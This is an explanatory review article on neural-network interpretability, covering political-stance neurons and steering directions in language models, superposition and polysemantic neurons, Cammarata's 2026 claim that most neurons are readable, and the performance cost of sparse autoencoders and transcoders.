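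To test whether the neurons affect a model's stance, the researchers copied their activations from a right-leaning model into the original model as it answered. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1), and the model's stance was the average score. The original Llama-3.1-8B leaned left on every topic, from −0.21 on science to −0.78 on race and the economy. Copying the general neurons' activations moved its answers to the right on all six topics. Copying those of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected the matching topic.

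These results are good evidence that copying the selected neurons can transfer a change of stance. They are weaker evidence that these neurons matter more than others, because Zhang and colleagues describe no comparison in which they copied the same number of random neurons. The general group is also almost seven times larger than a topic-specific group, which might partly explain its wider effect.

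### Freezing the general neurons

Zhang and colleagues did include a random control in their next experiment. They fine-tuned the models on right-leaning answers about one topic while preventing training from changing the output weights of the general neurons. They measured the unwanted spread to the other five topics as

spread = √(average over the five other topics of (new stance − original stance)²)

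Stance runs from −1 to 1, so a spread of 0.6 is large. Averaging their results over the six training topics gives the following figures:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Reduction from freezing the general neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 35% |
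| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 38% |

The choice of neurons matters, since freezing random ones made little difference or, in Llama-3.1-8B, slightly increased the spread. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement from freezing the identified neurons as about 20% on average. For three of the models, this figure matches the absolute drop, such as from 0.63 to 0.42, so the relative improvement is larger than they suggest. Well over half of the spread still remained. The benefit also varied by topic. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing cut the spread from crime training by 49%, but from science training by only 8%.

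One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stance spreads through these neurons. When the researchers widened the selection of frozen neurons from the top 5% to the top 25%, the average spread in Llama-3.1-8B rose again from 0.42 to 0.58. The larger group contains the smaller one, so if the stance spread through the original neurons, freezing them along with others should have limited the spread at least as well. Zhang and colleagues think the wider selection separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. Another possibility is that training makes the change elsewhere, for example in attention, when it can't change enough neurons.

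The paper's claim that the method does not reduce the model's overall utility is poorly supported. The evaluation used automatic scores for the grammar of the political answers and their relevance to the question. The grammar scores on IDEOINST were between about 0.03 and 0.05 for every version of every model, so they may be too insensitive to detect damage. Neither score tests mathematics, factual knowledge, coding or loss on ordinary text, so we don't know how much freezing these neurons degrades the model's general capability.

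### Political perspective in attention heads

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for political perspective in attention heads rather than neurons. Attention heads are the units within an attention layer that each carry information between positions. The researchers asked Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, and recorded every head's output just before the statement began. For each head, they trained a probe to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records. The score runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

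Kim and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the politicians with the real one. In each model, the probe on the best head reached a correlation of about 0.85 on politicians it hadn't been trained on. When they shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. They also applied the probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. The probes on the 32 best heads together predicted each outlet's political slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had picked up more than the politicians' voting records.

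To steer the models, they added each probe's direction to the output of its head:

new output = old output + α × σ × direction

Here σ is the typical variation along that direction, and α sets the strength. Positive α pushes the text towards conservative positions and negative α towards liberal ones. The models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues, and GPT-4o rated their slant, agreeing closely with a politically balanced group of ten people. The correlation between α and slant was 0.61 for Llama-2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models, so steering worked but not reliably. The text became incoherent when α went above 30 or below −30. For gun control and climate change, pushing towards liberal positions also made the essays much longer.

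Steering attention heads in the early and middle layers was effective, while steering from the middle layers to the last had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found most of their political neurons in the topmost layers. The two studies used different models and different parts of the network, so they don't contradict each other. But the late neurons may mainly put into words a stance that earlier layers have determined.

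A later test suggests that much of what the probes detect is what the model associates with a politician's name, whether or not the task involves politics. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, gave models the names of the same American politicians but asked them only to spell each name backwards. The best heads still predicted the politicians' ideology with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 when the models were about to write a political statement.

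Nourji also tested whether the findings hold outside the United States. For 695 members of the European Parliament who served from 1999 to 2004, the best heads reached only 0.42 to 0.67. The age of the data doesn't explain the gap, because results for the American Congresses of the same years were nearly as good as those for the recent Congress. The heads that worked best for Americans tended to work best for Europeans, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings. Nourji didn't intervene on the heads, so it isn't known whether steering them would change European political text in the same way.

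### A party direction, and what it carries

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to look for a direction in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. A trained probe at layer 18 achieved an AUC of 0.945, meaning that it gives a random Republican tweet a more Republican score than a random Democratic tweet 94.5% of the time. Using the difference between the two parties' average activations instead gave an AUC of only 0.715. A search for neurons that relies on mean differences could therefore miss much of what a trained probe would find.

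The tweets are labelled by party membership, which isn't quite the same as stance. Unless the training and test tweets come from different politicians, a probe can also gain accuracy by recognising individual writing styles.

Tam then pushed the model along this direction on 150 political prompts. A rightward push made the model call Medicare for All "a nightmare for taxpayers", and a leftward push made it call the policy more equitable. Other prompts didn't follow this pattern. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the rightward push produced an argument that a court of 13 would be constitutional, while the leftward push produced text in which Barack Obama called the idea a "grave threat" to democracy. On repealing Obamacare, both pushes produced text that opposed repeal, but with different authorities cited. The direction seems to encode each party's speakers, sources and vocabulary at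 least as much as its positions.

Steering also made the model attribute invented quotations to real people, including a Republican congressman at the weakest setting. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to change a model's politics without harming its other abilities. The pushes were 15–30% of the size of the model's internal state, so they could have disrupted the model whatever their direction. A comparison with equally large pushes in random directions would show how much of the fabrication is due to the political direction.

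With the direction removed, the model wrote a plain biography of Bernie Sanders, but its completion about Medicare for All still had a conservative slant. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or reappear in later layers. A position on the axis can also have no visible effect. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) analysed a partisan axis in the same layer and found that the instruction-tuned model's text was centred at 0.169, but this offset didn't appear as a political stance in the text.

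### The influence of the questionnaire

The form of the questions can affect all of these results. Zhang and colleagues instructed their models to write from "a leaning perspective" without naming it, and their judge could only answer left or right, so there was no category for balanced answers. They also tested the neurons on two other questionnaires, the Political Compass and the IDRlabs Ideologies Test, but reworded the questions to resemble IDEOINST. The neurons' effect therefore carried over to new statements, but it wasn't tested in a different format.

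In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) also took their contrast pairs from the Political Compass, and used them to reduce political bias in Mistral and DeepSeek models. Such questionnaires ask people to agree or disagree with statements. If agreement is more often the left-wing answer in a contrast set, the search may find neurons or directions for agreement and label them left-wing. Balancing the statements so that agreement is left-wing as often as it is right-wing would remove this problem.

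A single left–right scale can also mix up different opinions. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn about this in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* and use several political dimensions instead. A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages with 11 versions of the prompt, and found that answers were most libertarian-left in English. A stance that shifts with language is difficult to attribute to a fixed set of neurons, unless the same neurons also account for the shift.

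## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Labels and searches both work best when a neuron responds to a single concept, and many neurons don't seem to. The standard example is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories. It responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), though they also argued there that patient study could make sense of such a network neuron by neuron. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts polysemantic, and one that responds to only one concept monosemantic.

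Cats and cars might share some property that the neuron detects, and *What are polysemantic neurons* considers whether it could be "sleekness". If the neuron detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should also activate it, but according to this account, experiments of this kind found that only cats and cars did. Many researchers concluded that the neuron had separate meanings and tried to explain why training would produce such a neuron.

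### Storing more features than there are neurons

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in very small networks. The input x is a list of made-up features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter one, h, and then recover the original:

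h = Wx

recovered x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W gives each feature a direction in the smaller space, Wᵀ reads the features back out along the same directions, and b is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the recovered list as accurate as possible.

How a network stores five features in two dimensions depends on how often the features occur. If they are nearly always present, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If they are rare, it stores all five in directions spaced 72° apart.

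Suppose that each arrow has a length of 1. The reading for each feature is then the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the arrow of the feature that is present. The cosine of 72° is 0.31 and the cosine of 144° is −0.81. If two features are present, their contributions add up. Setting every constant in b to −0.31 gives the following readings:

| Feature | Direction | Only feature 1 present | After the constant and ReLU | Features 1 and 3 present | After the constant and ReLU |
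|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, its neighbours wrongly read 0.31. The constant removes this interference, and ReLU removes the negative readings. Feature 1 now reads 0.69 instead of 1, but longer arrows can correct this. With a length of about 1.2 and a constant of about −0.45, a single feature at full strength reads 1 and the others read 0.

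The scheme fails badly when features 1 and 3 occur together, because the network misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. This matters less when features are rare. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.1% of inputs, so the network gains three extra features and makes few mistakes. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together in 81% of them, and the mistakes outweigh the benefit of the extra features.

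Now suppose the two dimensions are two neurons, the first measuring the horizontal direction and the second the vertical. Feature 2 gives the second neuron an activation of 0.95, and feature 3 gives it 0.59. Someone who inspected only the second neuron would find that it fires for two unrelated things. The network can still tell the features apart because the first neuron's activation is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3.

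Larger networks have far more room for this. A space with 1,000 dimensions can have only 1,000 directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy, compressed version of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

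They also say that it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. Their experiment gave the network more features than it had dimensions and penalized it for losing any of them. A real network might instead ignore most of what it could represent, or use one neuron for a broader concept.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns that people often treat the two as the same, and gives other possible causes of polysemanticity.

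One explanation is that a layer may have fewer features than neurons, but the features point in directions that don't line up with single neurons. For example, a network can multiply x and y by computing (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting. If x is 3 and y is 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25, or 6. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron involved responds to both, although there are only two quantities to store. Rotating the axes is enough to separate the features here, but not under superposition, where there are more features than axes.

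A network could also represent some information in a way that doesn't correspond to any direction, or memorize data through patterns that don't break down into features. Finally, the neuron may respond to a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. A commenter on the post imagines a neuron that tracks entropy, a quantity from thermodynamics. It would fire more when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, which would look like two unrelated meanings to someone who hadn't studied thermodynamics.

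The post gives no confirmed case of these alternatives in a real model, and its author still expects superposition to explain a substantial share of polysemantic neurons. AlexNet, another early image network, provides some evidence for misaligned directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, gave more complete and understandable explanations than its neurons. A layer can't have more principal components than neurons, so this result doesn't require superposition.

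The superposition explanation also depends on features being directions, which recent experiments have called into question. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he added it. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. A direction can therefore have different effects at different strengths, so separating features into directions may not be enough to give each direction a single meaning. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show that models use such vectors on their own.

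### A new reading of the cat and car neuron

In his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", which IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) dates to 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that he and the rest of the field misread the evidence for superposition, including the examples in *Zoom In*. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the features. They would then avoid the loss of capability that comes from substituting the second network's output for the original activations.

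Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account from the following day, describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the cat and car neuron. Earlier researchers relied partly on feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that this process tended to add whiskers and fur, which made neurons look as if they represented animals. The team constrained the process to follow the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what suppressed the neuron most.

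Researchers concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. It responded to cats and cars, but also to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, had the opposite effect.

The neuron's responses to flames and fireboats are good evidence that it detects V shapes, since nobody who thought it stood for cats and cars would have predicted them. They also contradict the earlier report that nothing else activated it. But many photographs contain something roughly V-shaped, so a stricter test would check that plain V shapes activate the neuron and that cat faces with a rounded outline don't. The explanation also has to cover cat legs, which are part of the original description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

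### The car feature among the dog neurons

In the other classic example, from 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit (a small set of connected neurons) in which the output of a car neuron seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition. The network appeared to store "car" as a combination of dog neurons, so that later neurons could recover it.

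For this to be true, some later neuron must read the combination. Cammarata now says that none does. According to Leiphone, AI agents traced the signals through the circuit and ablated parts of it, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Signals from cars and dogs each pick up the information that the object is facing forwards, then continue into the separate circuits that recognize cars and dogs.

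This removes important evidence, because the circuit was the only one *Zoom In* presented as an example of superposition, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. Such circuits may still exist but be hard to find by following strong connections, since superposition would spread a feature thinly over many neurons.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives some evidence for the older view in the same network. It found that sparse autoencoders could split some polysemantic neurons in the early layers into features with a more consistent meaning. But Leiphone reports that in Cammarata's own experiments, the features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the neurons did. Both findings can be true if the autoencoders produce more specific features for some neurons and broader ones for others.

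### Retraining the image network

Researchers could not make sense of most neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Leiphone puts the usual estimate of readable neurons there at 5%. Cammarata attributes this to design problems that overloaded the network's later layers, made worse by weak tools for studying them. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using newer design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

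This is the most important vision result for capability. If design changes that help a network learn also make it more readable, readability needn't reduce performance. Leiphone quotes Cammarata as saying that better-performing models are easier to interpret. The clearest way to check this would be to report each version's accuracy next to its share of readable neurons, with readability judged by raters who don't know which version they are seeing.

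Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. Superposition suggests that each neuron in a smaller network should instead respond to more unrelated things.

The most extreme version of this test reduced one early layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 before training the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream, so information can't bypass it. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were still readable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a more complicated set.

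The squeeze experiment is a good test of the claim that a network combines unrelated things in one neuron whenever it has too few neurons, but a weaker test of the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which says that superposition also requires rare features. Curves and circles are common in photographs, and when features were common, the toy network represented only the most important ones. Repeating the experiment on a layer that represents rare things, such as individual people or breeds of dog, would be more informative.

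### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning early in training and gradually adds others related to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would find no connection.

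In Leiphone's longer example from vision, a neuron for rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

A polysemantic neuron can therefore look the same whether superposition or recursive generalization produced it. With superposition, the grouping of features is nearly arbitrary, since the network could have combined others just as well. Recursive generalization groups features that are actually related, so researchers can learn something from the grouping.

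People can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. The link from rapeseed to broccoli takes several steps, each using a different kind of similarity. The annotators in the BERT study saw patterns even in random directions, so a plausible explanation of a neuron isn't strong evidence by itself.

The idea can be tested on copies of the network saved during training. If the neuron responded to "iy" first, "diy" later and "do it yourself" last, that order would support the proposed chain. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow in this way and has seen the pattern everywhere he looked. Comparing these chains with ones that people invent for randomly chosen pairs of concepts would show how much of his success in finding the pattern could be due to chance.

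### The audit of a language model

The essay's best-known numbers come from Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata counts the two signs of a neuron's activation separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimated the following:

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
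- about 2–4% aren't yet understood

These figures are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata credits better tools and more modern models for the change, and says that models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

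If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and many of those have a different job at each. The last category, at 2–4% of poles, would still include roughly 18,000 to 37,000 poles in a model with 458,752 neurons, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Cammarata warns against relying on the exact numbers, because they depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes, on the layer, and on what counts as one thing. He included them because early readers wanted at least a rough figure. He estimates that about 97% of the neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, looking only at strong activations in small samples.

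### How other researchers responded

Leiphone reports that roon, a researcher at OpenAI, called the essay an important moment in the history of science. Others were much less impressed. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes the criticisms that MIT Technology Review reported on 19 October:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.
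- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public a false impression of the field.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

IBTimes UK adds that Nanda thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

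In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responded to people who dismiss the field and called its pace of innovation incredible, so he is not hostile to interpretability in general. He wrote this for a meeting that Goodfire, where Cammarata works, organized with Anthropic.

Cammarata accepted part of the criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that some people have taken his claims too far, that the news isn't a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also promised technical results on modern language models.

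Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published those results on 10 November in a paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper partly answers the complaint that the essay was only a hunch, because it includes measurements that others can repeat. It is also more cautious than the essay. Most of the neurons had one function, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest, but some were "genuinely polysemantic".

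Some encouraging results also predated the essay. inneratom-ai credits Transluce with showing in November 2025 that small circuits built from neurons can accurately reproduce a model's behaviour. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, so explanations need no more neurons than autoencoder features. But their study of how a model matches verbs to subjects is far from explaining how a model plans or reasons, so having readable units had not made complex behaviour easy to explain.

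Two later replies support a limited version of Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

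Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream than among the neurons. In the small transformer that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues studied, for example, 12,288 neurons add their outputs to a stream of only 768 numbers. When they split the model's weights into simple pieces, they found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons. This is the result one would expect if the neurons didn't encode a larger set of features, but it comes from one small model and one method of counting.

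### What counts as one concept

Much of the disagreement depends on how people count the things a neuron responds to. The table shows the count for Cammarata's Titanic neuron under different rules. The activation levels are hypothetical.

| Smallest activation counted | What the neuron responds to | Jobs, if related subjects count as one | Jobs, if each subject counts separately |
|---|---|---|---|
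| 8 | The Titanic | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | The Titanic and other voyages | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | The Titanic, other voyages and steam engines | 1 | 3 |

An auditor using the generous rule will call this neuron clean at every level, while one using the strict rule will call it polysemantic once weaker activations count. Neither is wrong about the network. The right rule depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know roughly what a passage is about can ignore the neuron's response to steam engines, but someone who plans to ablate the neuron can't, because ablating it will also change how the network handles texts about steam engines.

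The weak activations would matter less if they had little effect on the model. The findings of Tigges and colleagues and of Oikarinen and Weng don't show whether this is true of models in general, so an audit can safely leave out weak activations only if someone has measured their effect in the same model.

Tigges and colleagues try to rely less on human categories by grouping a neuron's activations according to which other parts of the network cause them and which parts use them. They call each group a mode. One neuron in their study has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Two passages that seem unrelated belong to the same mode if the network processes them the same way. This is a better basis for comparison than an annotator's sense of what belongs together, but researchers still have to decide how similar two cases must be to share a mode.

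The choice of texts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The model Goodfire tested may be different, because its routing depends much less on what the token is. testingthewaters's doubts about unfamiliar text also apply here. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

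### Knowing the parts and knowing the computation

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be right because they describe different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of poles that have one main function, while Hilton's is about how much researchers understand of everything a model does. Hilton's number is better read as a judgement than a measurement, because there is no agreed way to measure a percentage of a network's inner workings.

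The gap could be so large because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in which one could directly affect the other. Its neurons are spread over 32 layers, and each one can affect neurons in all later layers through the residual stream. A complete list of neuron descriptions would explain none of these connections. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) made a similar point, that fully reverse-engineering a network required both meaningful neurons and meaningful circuits between them.

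The number of neurons involved also grows with the size of the model. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, compared with 14,000 for the smallest. Even if each neuron had a clear description, a person couldn't follow 286,000 of them through a single step of the model's reasoning without some way to summarize what they do together.

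Some of the connections are also misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that even perfectly readable parts would have to communicate through the narrow residual stream. This can create strong connections between parts that are never active together, which suggest a function that doesn't exist. Anthropic's researchers had already found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. The paper still treats neurons as polysemantic, but this problem comes from the residual stream, so it would remain even if Cammarata were right about the neurons.

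## Replacing neurons with learned features, and the performance this costs

Researchers who thought superposition had mixed up the concepts in a network's neurons needed a way to separate them. From 2023, the usual tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns its own set of features from another network's activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, and a decoder, which turns those values back into activations. In the basic version that Gao and colleagues describe,

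z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₀) + b₁)

reconstructed x = W₂z + b₀

Here x is the list of activations at one token position, usually taken from the residual stream or an MLP layer, and z is the list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction is therefore a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₀ and b₁ to minimize

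(distance between x and reconstructed x)² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty with strength λ. Without the penalty, an SAE could copy its input without separating anything, because it has enough features to do so.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the constants are zero. A feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs x perfectly with a value of 5. Two features along the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reconstruct it perfectly, with values of 3 and 4. The penalty is 5λ in the first case and 7λ in the second, so training favours the single feature. If the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for politics, the SAE has found a concept that was spread over both entries of x.

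The penalty also makes feature values too small. If λ is 1, a value of 5 gives a loss of 5, but a value of 4.5 gives a loss of 4.75, because the penalty falls by 0.5 while the reconstruction error grows by only 0.25. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. The SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's collection for its Gemma 3 models, instead have a separate threshold for each feature and are trained with a penalty on the number of active features.

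Two Anthropic papers made the method popular. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) applied it to the MLP layer of a one-layer language model. The median SAE feature scored 12 on an interpretability scale from 0 to 14, compared with 0 for the median neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model keep bringing up the bridge in its answers.

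Their largest SAE had 34 million features, but Gao and colleagues point out that only 12 million of them were still in use after training. The rest were "dead", meaning they didn't activate once in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their own 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 by changing its initialization and adding a loss term that trains dead features.

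### A politics feature in GPT-2 small

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists one in GPT-2 small with the automatic labels "terms related to political topics" and "references to politics and political issues". It is active on 0.018% of tokens, or about one in 5,600. These are some of the texts that activate it:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| "a negative outlook on politics" | 45.6 |
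| "Center for Responsive Politics" | 22–24 |
| "modern geopolitics" | 22.4 |
| "politicized" | up to 12.5 |
| "global affairs" | 6.2 |
| "realpolitik" | 4.8 |

The next tokens that the feature promotes most include "correctness", "governing" and "clinton".

The labels are broader than these examples justify. In every listed passage except the one about global affairs, the feature fires on part of a word that contains "polit". It looks more like a detector for "politics" and related words than for politics as a topic, and it might miss a report on a Senate vote that never uses those words. The SAE may well have other features for senators and elections, so anyone who wanted to monitor political text would have to find all the related features.

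### Reading a model and running it on the reconstruction

A researcher can read the politics feature by copying the model's activations into the SAE and looking at z, which doesn't change the model's output. Performance drops only when the later layers receive the reconstruction instead of x.

Researchers sometimes add the SAE's reconstruction error back in as a separate term. The model then behaves exactly as before, but this doesn't show that the features are good. Even an SAE that always output zeros would preserve the model's behavior, because the error term would contain the entire activation.

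This issue matters especially for transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer instead of reconstructing their own input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with one and traced how features affected one another.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes two ways of running such a replacement. For a given prompt, researchers can keep the original attention patterns and add the errors back at each layer, which reproduces the original activations exactly. They can also run the model entirely on the transcoder's reconstructions, but then its top prediction matches the original model's on only about 50% of prompts.

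Open-source versions have similar gaps. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. This score is the share of influence on the output that passes through features, so about a fifth passes through unexplained error terms.

A replacement that predicted perfectly could still describe the wrong computation. Suppose a model first combines A and B into C, then combines C and D into the answer. A cross-layer transcoder might get the same answer by adding up several direct contributions from the first layer, leaving out the intermediate step. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows that this can happen in a small logical network with known workings, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. The paper's evidence from real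 language models is preliminary.

### Why "loss recovered" looks so good

Papers on SAEs often report the substitution cost as a percentage:

loss recovered = (zero-ablated loss − reconstructed loss) / (zero-ablated loss − original loss)

Zeroing the activations in the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers computed, which is why the percentages look so high. The table assumes an original loss of 2.0 and a zero-ablated loss of 12, and its last column uses the 2020 scaling formula.

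| Loss on the reconstruction | Loss recovered | Rise in perplexity | Training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 5% | 63% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 22% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 65% | 1.6% |
| 3.0 | 90% | 172% | 0.05% |

An SAE that recovers 95% of the loss may therefore leave a model performing as if it had received less than 2% of its training.

By one 2024 estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result known at the time was 10%, which Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The estimate was rough because it relied on extrapolating from scaling curves, and most papers didn't report enough figures to convert their results into compute. SAE researchers largely accepted the point, but some argued that a tool can be useful for studying a model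 despite a large loss of effective compute.

### Substitution costs in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods lose less performance, though the best figures come from favourable conditions. *ReSAE* (2026) introduces a type of SAE designed to replace several layers at once. Replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B, with 320 features active at a time, raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398. This is a 15% rise in perplexity, equivalent by the 2020 formula to keeping about a third of the training compute. But each SAE received the original model's activations as input, so errors from earlier replacements didn't affect later ones.

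Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the SAE fixed and trained a small adjustment to the language model so that it worked better with the SAE's reconstructions. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, this reduced the performance loss by 30–55%. But the features now describe a slightly different model, so anyone who wants to explain the original would have to check that the adjustment hasn't changed the behaviour in question.

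The loss in performance also depends on how much of the model researchers replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that image models' accuracy stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late MLP layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position in the image.

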